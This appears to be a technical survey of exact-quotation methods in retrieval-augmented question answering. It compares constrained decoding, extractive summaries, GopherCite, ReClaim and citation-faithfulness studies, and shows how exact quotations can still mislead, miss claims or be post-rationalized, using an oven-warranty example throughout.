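The five words in brackets are an exact, continuous piece of S3, but on their own they mean the opposite. Allowing only whole sentences prevents this, because the quotation would have to begin with "Neither".

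A number can also easily become wrong when a system copies only part of it. Signé and colleagues asked several systems how many aircraft had flown commercially in breach of American safety rules. The correct answer was 117. NEST, a system that copies pieces of the source mainly to write faster, copied only one digit of the number and gave the wrong total. A test that looks only for matching text would pass that digit because it was copied exactly.

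### Whole sentences that mislead

The café owner's system could follow the whole-sentence rule and still quote only S1: "The warranty covers parts for two years." The oven is 18 months old, so the owner would reasonably conclude that the warranty covers a broken part. S1 is exact, complete and true, but whether the part is covered depends on S3.

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes that missing context matters in fact-checking only if including it would change the verdict. Adding S3 to S1 changes the answer for the café owner but not for someone with an oven at home. Whether a quotation leaves out something decisive therefore depends on the question, and no rule about the form of quotations can detect such an omission.

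In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) measured how often copied text misleads. They collected 1,600 summaries of 100 news articles, produced by 16 systems that only copy sentences or parts of sentences. Two annotators checked each summary against its article and found at least one problem in 484 (30.3%). The table shows the five kinds of problem, and some summaries had more than one.

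| Problem | What goes wrong | Share of summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect coreference | a word such as "he" or "that" now refers to the wrong thing | 3.9% |
| Incomplete coreference | such a word refers to nothing, or could refer to several things | 15.4% |
| Incorrect discourse | a connecting word or fragment creates a false link | 1.1% |
| Incomplete discourse | a sentence depends on a neighbour that is missing | 10.7% |
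| Other misleading information | the selection gives a wrong impression in some other way | 4.9% |

One article about Mount Everest reported that most climbers don't reach the summit, that they leave thousands of pounds of rubbish behind, and that this is why a team from the Indian army planned a clean-up. One system copied the first and third statements but left out the second. In its summary, "That's why" refers to the climbers' failure to reach the summit, so the army seems to be collecting rubbish because climbing Everest is hard.

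Another system joined "More than 200 climbers have died" with "to clean up the trash", although the article said they died trying to climb the mountain. Restricting the system to whole sentences would have prevented this second error but not the first.

Quoting the warranty can produce both kinds of coreference error. If S3 appears alone, readers can't tell what "neither period" refers to. If a system put S3 after a sentence from another document about six-month and twelve-month service plans, "neither period" would seem to refer to those plans.

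The rates depend heavily on how a system selects its sentences. Taking the first three sentences of an article caused the fewest problems, because those sentences usually belong together. The two systems with the most problems picked whatever text best matched a human-written summary, often from the middle of the article. This suggests a builder should prefer runs of neighbouring sentences. In the warranty example, quoting S1 to S3 as one block would avoid every problem described here.

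The figures come from news summaries by systems that predate today's language models, so they are a poor estimate of how often a current model would mislead readers this way. The figure for the last category may also be low, because Zhang, Wan and Bansal counted a summary as misleading only if both annotators marked it, and both marked 79 of the 149 summaries that at least one had marked.

ExtEval, an automatic checker from the same study, caught 28 of the 60 incorrect references that annotators had found and wrongly flagged 4 others. A simple program fixed 16 of those 28 by replacing the unclear word with the right name. In a quotation, the reader has to be able to see such a change. Editors put the added name in square brackets, and a builder could do the same if the display clearly separates added words from copied ones.

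Another option is to keep the quotation unchanged and check it in context. *VeriTrail* (2025) describes a system that selects sentences as evidence for a claim but doesn't judge the claim from those sentences alone, because they may be ambiguous. When the sentences come from an original source text, a model reads all of that text before giving a verdict.

### Exact sentences that don't support the answer

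A quotation can also be exact but irrelevant. GopherCite's evaluation gives a good idea of how much the choice of quotation matters. Human raters saw a question, an answer and a quotation, and judged whether the answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply in conversation, and whether it was supported. An answer counted as supported only if the quotation convinced them that the whole answer was true.

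For comparison, Menick and colleagues paired correct answers to 115 factual questions with text from the Wikipedia page that contained each answer.

| Answer and quotation | Plausible and supported |
|---|---|
| Correct answer, random sentence from the page | 3.5% |
| Correct answer, first sentence of the page | 19.1% |
| Correct answer, sentence with the most similar wording | 51.3% |
| Correct answer, passage chosen by a person | 83.5% |
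| GopherCite, first answer | 50.4% |
| GopherCite, best of 64 answers | 80.0% |

In the first four rows, the answer is always correct and the quotation always exact, yet the share of good responses ranges from 3.5% to 83.5%. With so few questions, each figure has a margin of error of up to about eight percentage points, so GopherCite's 80% is close to the result for passages chosen by people. GopherCite reaches that figure only with 64 attempts per question.

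Questions that ask for explanations were harder. GopherCite's best version scored 66.9% on 121 of them. Before training, the same underlying model scored 20.7% when it wrote its own quotations under the mask, and 42.1% when it wrote only the answer and software attached the most similar sentences from the search results. Both of these setups quoted real text, so exactness can't explain the difference between them. The software also quoted two more sentences than the answer contained, which may have helped.

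Two of GopherCite's failures show why the raters had to judge plausibility and support separately. Asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite answered that they are the only fruit with seeds there. The quotation fully supports this answer, but the answer doesn't explain why. Asked what day the pubs ran dry in a poem about a rugby match, it gave a date in March 1977 and quoted four lines of the poem that contain no date.

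### Claims that go beyond their quotations

The mask doesn't restrict free text, so a model can add details that the quotation lacks. This is the main weakness Zhang, Chen and colleagues found when they tested 14 models on clinical guidelines. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should be told about taking 81 milligrams of aspirin a day from the twelfth week. The quotation includes the dose and purpose but no starting date.

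A judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, compared each claim with its quotations. On a sample of 70 cases, its verdicts matched those of two human annotators about as well as theirs matched each other. The same model then searched everything the answering model had read for the missing evidence. The second column below counts only claims fully supported by their own quotations. The third adds claims for which the search found the rest of the evidence.

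| Model | Fully supported by its quotations (%) | With evidence found later (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |

So most of the evidence was in the guidelines, but the models had quoted too little of it. Of the 401 claims that Claude Opus 5's quotations did not fully support, 347 contained an extra detail, such as the starting date. Another 40 made a recommendation stronger than it was in the source, 9 applied a recommendation to too many patients, and 5 presented an association as a cause. A token mask would hardly help here, because 99.5% of this model's quotations were already exact.

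Longer claims were less often fully supported, since they contain more details to back up. But length doesn't fully explain the difference between models, because Claude Opus 5 did worse than GPT-5.4 on short, medium and long claims. When the researchers changed the prompt to require support for every point, most models improved, though a gap remained. The test was relatively favourable to the models, because GPT-4o mini had generated the questions from the guidelines, so the guidelines should have contained the answers.

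A builder can add a second check of whether the quotations support the claim. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes a fact-checking system in which software first drops every quotation that doesn't match its source. A model acting as an auditor must then confirm that it has checked the context and that the quotations cover the whole claim. If the claim compares numbers, each number needs its own quoted value, and all the values must refer to the same period. Unlike the string match, the auditor can make mistakes.

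### Exact quotations from false sources

A claim can be false even when a quotation fully supports it. Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out false answers. Raters judged 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.4% were rated truthful in a separate comparison with trusted answers.

When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Both quotations are genuine, but the first is advertising and the second describes a fictional world.

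Gopher, the model GopherCite was built from, gave truthful answers 31.0% of the time without quoting anything. TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful, and Gopher gave more answers of this kind, so the result doesn't show that quoting made the model less truthful in general. The two models were nearly equal on answers that were both truthful and informative, at 22.2% for GopherCite and 21.2% for Gopher.

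Menick and colleagues think that requiring a model to quote may encourage some of the false answers. Hardly anyone has written that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings, so the model has little to quote in support of the true answer. But GopherCite correctly answered that people use all of their brain, because it had found an article debunking the popular myth.

Some true statements can't be quoted. To support the claim that no American president was an AI researcher, a system would have to list every president's occupations. A quotation can also be accurate but cherry-picked, for example from a study whose results other researchers failed to reproduce. Menick and colleagues suggest having a second model look for quotations against the claim.

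The source may even have been written by another language model. In Wang's project, a model from the Qwen family wrote the encyclopedia. Wang checked 100 of the extracted facts and found that the quotation supported the fact every time, but explicitly doesn't claim that the facts are correct. Some of the extracted facts are about whether a plant is poisonous to people or pets, and no one had reviewed these at the time of publication. A reader could easily mistake an exact quotation saying that a plant is harmless for a botanist's statement.

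### Whether the quotation led to the answer

An exact quotation also doesn't guarantee that the model based its answer on the quoted sentence. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful only if the document both supports the statement and helped cause the model to make it. The model may instead post-rationalize, which means it produces an answer from its training and then looks for a passage to support it.

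The output can be identical whether or not the model based its answer on S3. A model that has learned that appliance warranties usually exclude businesses may answer "no" for that reason and attach S3 afterwards. A builder can test for this by changing S3 to "Both periods also apply to commercial use" and asking the question again. If the model still answers "no", S3 was probably not the reason.

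Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model that Cohere trained for RAG, by adding a short phrase from one of its answers to another document and asking the same question again. They reasoned that a model that had used its sources properly should not cite that document for the phrase if the phrase was added without any relevant facts. Command R+ cited the document for the phrase in 12% of cases when the document was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

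Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model, and added a control without the planted words. In the control, the model still cited the document every time, because the test selects documents the model has already cited. This makes the last of the three results hard to interpret.

When the researchers altered a relevant passage that the model had not cited, the model switched its citation to that passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on one based on other web pages. In one case, the model had correctly cited an article on Heath Ledger for the statement that he plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. After the researchers added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model cited the summary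 instead.

These rates are not directly comparable with the 57% for Command R+. The models differ, and Command R+ could cite several documents for one phrase, while Khan and Bhuyan's prompt required exactly one citation per sentence.

Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had built from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning to train for correct answers. The training didn't make any of them cite more faithfully. The experiment could have reliably detected a change of about seven percentage points. One agent was three points worse on the web pages.

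Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the switched citations may be reasonable, since the altered passage did contain the planted words and a model told to answer from the passages could therefore cite it. Both studies also tested document numbers rather than quotations. If the model had to quote a whole sentence, the reader would see an unfinished remark at the end of a plot summary and probably notice that something was wrong.

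How the model arrived at S3 makes little difference to the café owner, since S3 settles the question. It matters more when the evidence is mixed, because a model that starts from a conclusion may quote only the sentences that support it. Menick and colleagues say they did not try to guarantee that GopherCite's quotations reflect the model's reasons. Even a model that quotes before it answers may ignore what it has quoted.

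### The case for exact quotation

Supporters of exact quotation can reply that it produces fewer kinds of error than free text does, and that these errors are easier to see. The most common errors in freely written summaries are wrong names and wrong statements about what someone did. Zhang, Wan and Bansal point out that neither can occur inside a copied sentence.

They also compare their results with earlier studies of freely written summaries from the same news collection. One study found that about 30% of the free summaries contained something that didn't follow from the article. In the copied summaries, only the two "incorrect" kinds of problem are as serious, and they affected at most 5.1%. Another study, which defined error more broadly, found problems in about 42% of free summaries, compared with 30.3% of copied ones. These comparisons are only approximate because the definitions and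 annotators differed and today's models write better summaries.

The clinical results also support the argument. Across all 14 models, 7,049 claims had at least one quotation that passed the check. The judge found that the quotations contradicted 2 of these claims and gave no support to 118. For nearly all the other claims that lacked full support, the quotations supported part of the claim, so a reader who compared the two could see which detail was missing.

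The reply's second claim, that the errors are easier to see, is only partly right. Incomplete references and connections were the most common problems in the copied summaries, and they are usually easy to notice. A reader who sees a quotation that starts with "But", or mentions "he" without a name, knows to check the source. The other three kinds of problem leave no such sign, and they affected up to 10% of the summaries. S1 also looks complete without S3. A link that opens the source at the quoted sentence, with the neighbouring sentences visible, would help the café owner more than any further restriction on the wording.

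### Checking the guarantee

A builder should test whether the four conditions hold in the finished product. The test is a string match:

1. Collect the marked quotations from answers as the reader sees them.
2. Search for each one in the original document, without using the decoder's index. If the index contains an error, a check against the index will miss it.
3. Divide the number of matches by the number of quotations. Signé and colleagues call the result extraction faithfulness accuracy (EFA).

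A loose matching rule can accept trivial quotations. The fact-checking system in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* ignores differences in quotation marks, dashes and spacing, but requires one unbroken match of at least two words and eight characters in the cited passage. EFA, as Signé and colleagues define it, has no minimum length and accepts a match in any retrieved passage, so the single word "the" would almost always pass. Even an empty quotation passes a simple substring test, which may be why 62,293 entries in Wang's database have no quotation.

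If the audit finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be above zero. Suppose a fraction p of all quotations is inexact. The chance of finding none in a random sample of n is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean sample, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 300 quotations, this gives 0.99%.

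| Quotations checked without a failure | Upper limit for the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 682 | 0.44% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

The third row applies to Gemini 3.8 Flash's quotations in the clinical test. One failure among the 300 quotations would raise the upper limit on the failure rate from 1.0% to about 1.6%. Other formulas give slightly different limits. For 100 checks without a failure, Wang reports that at least 96.3% of cases are good, so up to 3.7% could fail.

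The calculation assumes that the quotations are independent. Quotations in the same answer often come from the same passage and can share the same fault, so sampling one quotation per answer is safer. Khan and Bhuyan dealt with the same problem by treating each question, with all its claims, as one statistical unit.

With a strict mask, any failure means that one of the conditions doesn't hold, so the builder should find the cause instead of just recording the failure rate. Random samples may miss rare faults, so it makes sense to add difficult cases, such as sources that contain square brackets, passages that end mid-sentence and text with unusual spacing.

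String matching takes little enough computation to run on every quotation before the reader sees it. Sampling is more useful for judgements that need a person, such as whether a quotation supports its claim or leaves out a decisive sentence. The same formula applies if reviewers find no misleading quotations. If they find 90 misleading quotations in a sample of 300, the estimate is 30%, give or take about five percentage points.

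## Effects on answer accuracy and on how many claims are covered

An answer can quote its sources exactly and still leave out most of what the reader needs. Claim recall measures this:

claim recall = needed claims that the answer states / all claims needed for a complete answer

A complete answer to the café owner needs four claims: S1, S2, S3 and the conclusion that the warranty does not cover the oven. A verbatim-only answer can include the first three, for a claim recall of 75%, but not the conclusion, because no sentence in the warranty mentions the oven. If the search misses S3, recall falls to 50% and the answer misleads the owner, who will think that the parts are still under warranty.

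The short mixed answer shown earlier, which gives the conclusion and quotes only S3, also has a recall of 50% because it leaves out S1 and S2, but it still answers the question. The simple count gives every claim equal weight, although claims often differ in importance.

TREC, a long-running series of evaluations for search systems, deals with this by sorting claims into two groups. According to the *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026), "vital" claims are indispensable to the answer, while "okay" claims are helpful but not essential. TREC's strict vital recall is the share of vital claims that the answer fully supports. Suppose S3 and the conclusion are vital and the other two claims are okay:

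| Answer | Claim recall | Strict vital recall |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim-only, with S1 to S3 | 75% | 50% |
| Verbatim-only, without S3 | 50% | 0% |
| Short mixed answer | 50% | 100% |
| Mixed answer with all four claims | 100% | 100% |

### Where claims get lost

If each claim appears in only one sentence, the recall of a verbatim-only answer is a product of three shares:

recall = share of claims that a source sentence states × share of those sentences that the search finds × share of the found sentences that the answer quotes

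With the whole warranty in the model's input, this is 3/4 × 1 × 1, or 75%. If the search misses S3, it is 3/4 × 2/3 × 1, or 50%. If the model then quotes only S1, it is 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2, or 25%. A better mask would not raise any of these figures, because a mask only prevents miscopying.

**Retrieval.** *CoverageBench* (2026) points out that a model can't include a fact that the search failed to find. A model that writes freely may still know the fact from its training, but a verbatim-only system can't use that knowledge.

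Xia, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Ground Every Sentence*, measured this loss with ReClaim, a system that copies source sentences and then writes a claim based on them. On ASQA and on ELI5, a set of questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, they gave the model either five passages selected because they held the needed information or the top five from an ordinary search. On ExpertQA, they compared search results with and without a second round of ranking. The answer score is the share of reference answers found for ASQA and claim recall for the other two sets. Citation support is the share of claims that follow from the quoted sentences.

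| Test set | Answer score, better passages | Answer score, ordinary search | Citation support, better passages | Citation support, ordinary search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 53.5 | 40.0 | 92.1 | 91.0 |
| ELI5 | 17.8 | 6.5 | 89.9 | 89.4 |
| ExpertQA | 14.0 | 12.2 | 90.1 | 87.2 |

On ELI5, claim recall fell by almost two thirds while citation support hardly changed, so a developer who monitored only the citations would not notice the loss. Giving the model ten search results instead of five recovered little, raising the scores to 40.8 on ASQA and 8.0 on ELI5.

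Mody (2026), in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found a similar pattern after shortening the retrieved text to the sentences most similar to the question before the model read it. As the share kept fell from a half to a tenth, citation precision stayed between 0.43 and 0.49, but the answers got worse. The model wrote its answers freely, so the decline came from the missing input, not from a restriction on the output.

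Even when the search finds the right passage, the system can miss the right sentence within it. In Recski and colleagues' test on research papers, the extractors differed mainly in how they balanced leaving out evidence against copying irrelevant text.

| Extractor | Evidence words that it found (%) | Copied words that were evidence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Small trained classifier | 45.4 | 65.4 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 40.9 | 44.7 |
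| GLM-5 | 53.8 | 44.5 |
| Mistral Small | 56.0 | 40.4 |
| Mistral Small, told to select more broadly | 73.0 | 34.2 |

The classifer had the best combined score, but it missed more than half of the words that the annotators had marked. It returned nothing for 60 of the 100 passages, although only 53 were irrelevant. The broader prompt found almost three quarters of the evidence, but two thirds of what it copied was not evidence. The better choice for a builder depends on which error does more harm. The café owner would spend a few seconds reading an extra sentence, but would get the opposite answer if S3 were missing.

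A system can raise its recall, the share of short answers it includes, by copying more text. *SEMQA* (Schuster, Lelkes and colleagues, 2023) showed this with QuoteSum, a collection of 4,009 human-written mixed answers to 1,376 questions. Each question, such as who plays the Beast in *Beauty and the Beast*, has several correct answers in different Wikipedia passages. A program that simply copied the first sentence of every passage included 40.0% of the short answers. Copying the first three sentences raised this to 77.4%, and copying five raised it to 93.6%, but the program's score for quoting the right words never rose above 35 out of 100. A trained model, Flan-T5 XL, reached 94.4% recall and scored 83.8 on the same measure of quoting. Selection can therefore work very well when the passages are short and nearly all of them contain an answer.

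Adding free text allows an answer to include conclusions that no single source sentence states, but the model then has to find evidence for them. In *GenProve*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking models to cite source sentences for every sentence they wrote and to label each relationship as quotation (copying the source), compression (condensing one or more source sentences) or inference (drawing a conclusion from them). A judge model scored the citations from 0 to 5 by comparing them with expert-checked reference answers, and also scored the text of the answers without the citations.

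| Model | Answer text | Quotation | Compression | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.24 | 4.33 | 1.09 | 0.19 |
| GLM-4.5 | 4.29 | 4.13 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5 | 4.14 | 2.39 | 1.97 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.02 | 3.42 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| GenProve (trained from Qwen3-8B) | 3.98 | 4.43 | 2.45 | 1.40 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that models are good at quotation but struggle with inference. Human raters scored 200 examples and found the same order for most models. But the scores exaggerate the gap. If the reference answer contains an inference and the model labels the same step "compression", the model gets zero for inference, even if it cited the right sentence. The text scores of about 4 suggest that the models usually reached the right conclusions. And because the "quotation" label allows small changes of wording, a model can score high on quotation without copying exactly.

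The results do suggest, more narrowly, that models are much better at identifying a sentence they have restated than at citing and labelling the evidence for a conclusion. The café owner's most useful claim will therefore probably have the weakest citation. Training improved both weaker categories, but it had to reward good answers as well as correct citations. When Wei and colleagues removed the reward for resembling the reference answer, the citation score rose from 51.2 to 60.3 out of 100, while BLEU, a measure of shared wording with the reference answer, fell from 42.2 to 24.6.

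### Why overlap scores penalise quotation

Many experiments don't measure claim recall at all. They compare the wording of the answer with a reference answer, often using ROUGE-L. This measure finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the series has L words, and the two texts have m and n words, then

ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

Suppose the reference answer to the café owner is "No, because the warranty excludes commercial use." S3 shares only the words "commercial use" with it, so quoting S3 scores 2 × 2 / (7 + 6), or 0.31. The false answer "Yes, because the warranty includes commercial use" shares five words with the reference and scores 2 × 5 / (7 + 7), or 0.71.

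The reference answer is a paraphrase, so an answer that quotes the source exactly loses points for its wording. FullCite's scores for facts, lists and summaries have this weakness too. The penalty is smaller when the reference answer contains quotations, as in QuoteSum.

One remedy is to compare quotations only with quotations. For each source, Schuster and colleagues measure how far the words the system quoted overlap with the words a person quoted. Both are copied from the same text, so their phrasing can't differ. They tested the measure on one version of Google's PaLM 2 with four and with five example answers, and on another version with five. It ranked these three set-ups in the same order as a slower method that relies on another language model. But it still favours short quotations. If the person quoted only "commercial use" and the system quoted all of S3, the overlap score is 0.5.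 An exact match score, which requires the two quotations to be identical, would be zero.

For names, dates and numbers, software can check whether the correct short answer appears in the text. This is how Xia and colleagues scored answers on ASQA. The check doesn't work for a claim such as "the warranty does not cover the oven", which people can express in many ways.

Judging each claim separately works for any wording. TREC uses GPT-4.1 to decide whether an answer supports each claim fully, partly or not at all. *Beyond Relevance* (2026) describes a variant that writes each claim as a question and answer, such as "Does the warranty apply to commercial use? No." S3 passes this test although it shares few words with the claim. The judge can make mistakes, and the result depends on who wrote the list of claims. For ELI5 and ExpertQA, a language model produced three claims from each reference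 answer, so the recall for each question can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

None of these recall measures penalises an answer for being too long, so a builder also needs to report the answer's length or the share of its text that is relevant.

### Masking compared with prompting: the CHyD experiment

Asking a model to quote changes what it writes, even without a mask. Schuster and colleagues prompted PaLM 2 with four example answers containing marked quotations, and separately with examples from the same collection that used ordinary sentence citations. They measured accuracy by having another model use PaLM 2's answers to answer more specific questions. The score was 45.3 with marked quotations and 39.0 with citations. The quotation format may therefore improve accuracy by itself, although this comparison covers only one model and one set of questions.

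Signé and colleagues measured what the mask adds. They compared CHyD with the same models following a similar prompt without a mask, a baseline they call SEMQA. They used four test sets:

| Test set | Subject | Questions | Average source length (tokens) | Reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | medicine | 2,816 | 5 | short phrases from the source |
| MESAQA | medicine | 2,999 | 831 | paraphrases |
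| QuoteSum | general knowledge | 451 | 139 | free text with quotations |
| SEMAeroSQuAD | aeronautics and space | 1,420 | 166 | free text with quotations |

Signé and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo and Qwen3-4B, running each test twice and averaging the results. They always supplied the correct source text, so retrieval errors don't affect the comparison. For SEMAeroSQuAD, they also ran a harder version with four distractors, similar passages that don't contain the answer.

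Their main measure was EFA, the share of quotations that match a retrieved passage word for word. The table gives EFA as a percentage, first for prompting and then for CHyD.

| Test set | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-Nemo | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 73.6 / 99.9 | 62.8 / 98.1 | 96.4 / 100.0 |
| MESAQA | 79.5 / 100.0 | 37.1 / 99.2 | 62.4 / 100.0 |
| QuoteSum | 86.7 / 100.0 | 79.3 / 98.4 | 93.9 / 99.8 |
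| SEMAeroSQuAD | 96.2 / 100.0 | 76.3 / 98.3 | 95.8 / 100.0 |
| SEMAeroSQuAD with distractors | 93.3 / 99.9 | 74.7 / 98.6 | 94.1 / 100.0 |

Without the mask, almost two thirds of Mistral-Nemo's quotations on MESAQA did not appear in the source. Some misquotations were harmless. For example, when asked who could now become an air traffic controller, Qwen quoted "anyone in the general public", where the source has "anyone irrespective of experience". The clinical test of 14 models showed that larger recent models need the mask less.

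The next table shows how many points CHyD gained or lost compared with prompting. Quotation F1 measures the overlap between the system's quotations and those in the reference answer. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

| Test set | F1, Llama | F1, Mistral | F1, Qwen | ROUGE-L, Llama | ROUGE-L, Mistral | ROUGE-L, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | +4.7 | +10.5 | −1.3 | +1.2 | +10.1 | −0.7 |
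| MESAQA | −6.1 | −2.9 | −6.2 | −0.6 | −3.4 | −1.2 |
| QuoteSum | −1.9 | −0.8 | −1.1 | −1.5 | −1.0 | −1.9 |
| SEMAeroSQuAD | +0.9 | −7.7 | −1.0 | +0.1 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| SEMAeroSQuAD with distractors | +1.1 | −12.6 | −2.8 | −0.2 | −3.5 | −0.9 |

Signé and colleagues describe the fluency trade-off as "practically non-existent", based on averages over the test sets. The average ROUGE-L score changed little, going from 44.7 to 44.5 with Llama, from 43.5 to 44.4 with Mistral and from 47.2 to 46.1 with Qwen.

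ROUGE-L fell in 12 of the 15 comparisons, usually by less than two points. Mistral's average rose only because a ten-point gain on MedMCQA outweighed losses on the other sets. The averages also leave out the test with distractors, where Mistral did worst. Its quotation F1 fell there from 51.6 to 39.0, and its answer recall (the share of answers whose quotations contain a correct answer) fell from 81.4% to 75.3%. Answer recall fell in 10 of the 12 comparisons for which Signé and colleagues report it, though mostly by less than 3.5 points. They marked which improvements were statistically significant but did not do the same for losses.

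Exact match, on the other hand, improved in 10 of 15 comparisons. The largest gain was again Mistral's on MedMCQA, from 30.9% to 41.5%.

Mistral's large gains and losses may have the same cause. Without a mask, it misquoted more often than the other models, so the mask overrode its choices most often. MedMCQA's source text averages only five tokens and apparently consists of the answer options, so a model that must copy something will usually produce a complete option. With five passages to choose from, the mask can lead the model into many irrelevant sentences, which is the first-word problem described earlier. Signé and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it suggests that builders should measure how often a model misquotes before adding a mask, and expect more side effects if that rate is high.

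The comparison also included NEST, a method from *Nearest Neighbor Speculative Decoding for LLM Generation and Attribution* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) designed to make answers faster to generate and easier to trace to their sources. At each step, NEST looks for places in the retrieved passages that resemble the current point in the answer, and makes the tokens that follow those places more likely. If the resemblance is close enough, it proposes a longer stretch of the source text that comes next. It keeps only the text before the first token that is too unlikely under the combined probabilities from the model and the retrieved passages.

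Most of the text that NEST copied was exact, with an EFA of at least 97% on every dataset except MedMCQA. But a high EFA doesn't show that the quotations are useful, because NEST copied whatever fitted the sentence. In its answer about air traffic controllers, it copied "traffic controller" and "of experience" from the source, but generated the actual answer, "Anyone". Its exact match scores ranged from 0.4% to 17.0%. On QuoteSum, it took between 5.0 and 9.5 seconds per answer, longer than CHyD with every model.

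Signé and colleagues also tested DistilBERT, a small, purely extractive model that marks the start and end of one span. On SEMAeroSQuAD, where the answer is usually a single name, date or number, its exact match was 66.2%, compared with 40.0% for the best CHyD model. It also had the highest exact match on QuoteSum, 55.9%, but its answer recall there was only 22.8%, because it can return just one span and the questions have several answers.

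On the medical datasets, DistilBERT's exact match fell to 2.2% and 1.2%. Signé and colleagues attribute this to a lack of specialised reasoning, but that explains only part of the drop. The reference answers in MESAQA are paraphrases, and no other system exceeded 6.3% on it. On MedMCQA, DistilBERT had the highest answer recall of any system, 63.1%, probably because it copied several answer options at once, including the right one, without choosing between them.

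**Declining to answer.** About a quarter of the SEMAeroSQuAD questions have no answer in the source. Signé and colleagues report that CHyD and prompting are about equally good at detecting them, with an accuracy between 80% and 88%. However, a system that answered every question would already be right 75% of the time on this measure. From the published scores one can calculate the share of unanswerable questions that the models correctly declined:

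| Model | Prompting | CHyD | Prompting, with distractors | CHyD, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58% | 57% | 43% | 43% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 41% | 30% | 26% | 21% |
| Qwen3-4B | 56% | 55% | 50% | 51% |

The mask made little difference to how often Llama and Qwen declined questions they should have declined, but Mistral declined fewer with it. More importantly, all three models answered at least four in ten of these questions. CHyD would make any quotation in those answers exact, which could make a baseless answer look well supported.

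CHyD was about as fast as prompting when the sources were short. On MESAQA it was slower, taking 6.0 to 6.6 seconds per answer compared with 1.6 to 2.5 seconds for prompting. On SEMAeroSQuAD, CHyD took less than a second with one passage and more than four seconds with five.

Signé and colleagues write that the delay grows with the number of quotations, but the length of the source seems to matter more in their figures. Five SEMAeroSQuAD passages together have about 830 tokens, almost the same as a MESAQA source, and in both cases CHyD took roughly four seconds longer than prompting. Building a compact suffix tree for so little text should take far less than four seconds, so much of the delay probably comes from the implementation rather than the method.

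### Quoting before claiming: ReClaim

ReClaim reverses GopherCite's order and quotes its evidence before it writes a claim. In its most successful version, two trained models take turns:

1. The first model reads the question, the retrieved passages and everything written so far. It then copies one or more whole sentences. A prefix tree of the source sentences limits its choices.
2. The second model reads only the quotations and claims written so far, and writes the next claim.
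3. The two models alternate until the answer is finished.

With c for the retrieved passages, the probability of the first pair is

P(quotation, claim | question, c) = P(quotation | question, c) × P(claim | quotation)

The claim now depends on the quotation. Because the second model isn't given the passages, it can't add details from sentences the first model did not quote.

To create training data, Xia and colleagues used Llama-3.1-405B to divide existing answers into clauses and find the source sentences that supported each one. A second model checked whether each clause followed from its sentences, and they discarded an example if any of its clauses scored below 0.8. This left about 13,200 examples, which they used to train two copies of Llama-3-8B.

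The table compares ReClaim with ordinary citation prompts, which ask the model to cite whole passages by number. Each cell gives the answer score followed by citation support.

| Method | ASQA | ELI5 | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation prompt, ChatGPT | 48.9 / 74.5 | 21.3 / 57.8 | 20.5 / 66.7 |
| Citation prompt, Llama-3-8B | 55.2 / 54.7 | 20.5 / 42.8 | 20.2 / 51.4 |
| ReClaim, one trained model | 53.3 / 68.2 | 19.9 / 69.4 | 16.4 / 70.0 |
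| ReClaim, two trained models | 53.5 / 92.1 | 17.8 / 89.9 | 14.0 / 90.1 |
| Answer from memory, citations added later | 28.9 / 13.7 | 16.8 / 17.4 | 25.4 / 11.2 |

With two models, the quoted sentences supported about 90% of claims on all three sets. Xia and colleagues report a 6.0% decrease in answer accuracy compared with ChatGPT. They averaged the three answer scores to get this figure, so a gain on ASQA offsets much larger losses elsewhere. Claim recall was 16% lower than ChatGPT's on ELI5 and 32% lower on ExpertQA.

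The last row helps explain the ExpertQA result. Answering from memory gave the highest claim recall of any method on that set, so the retrieved passages evidently lacked much of what the experts considered important. A system restricted to those passages omits that material even if it is true. But when citations were added afterwards to the answers from memory, they supported only 11.2% of the sentences, so a reader would have had no good way to check those answers.

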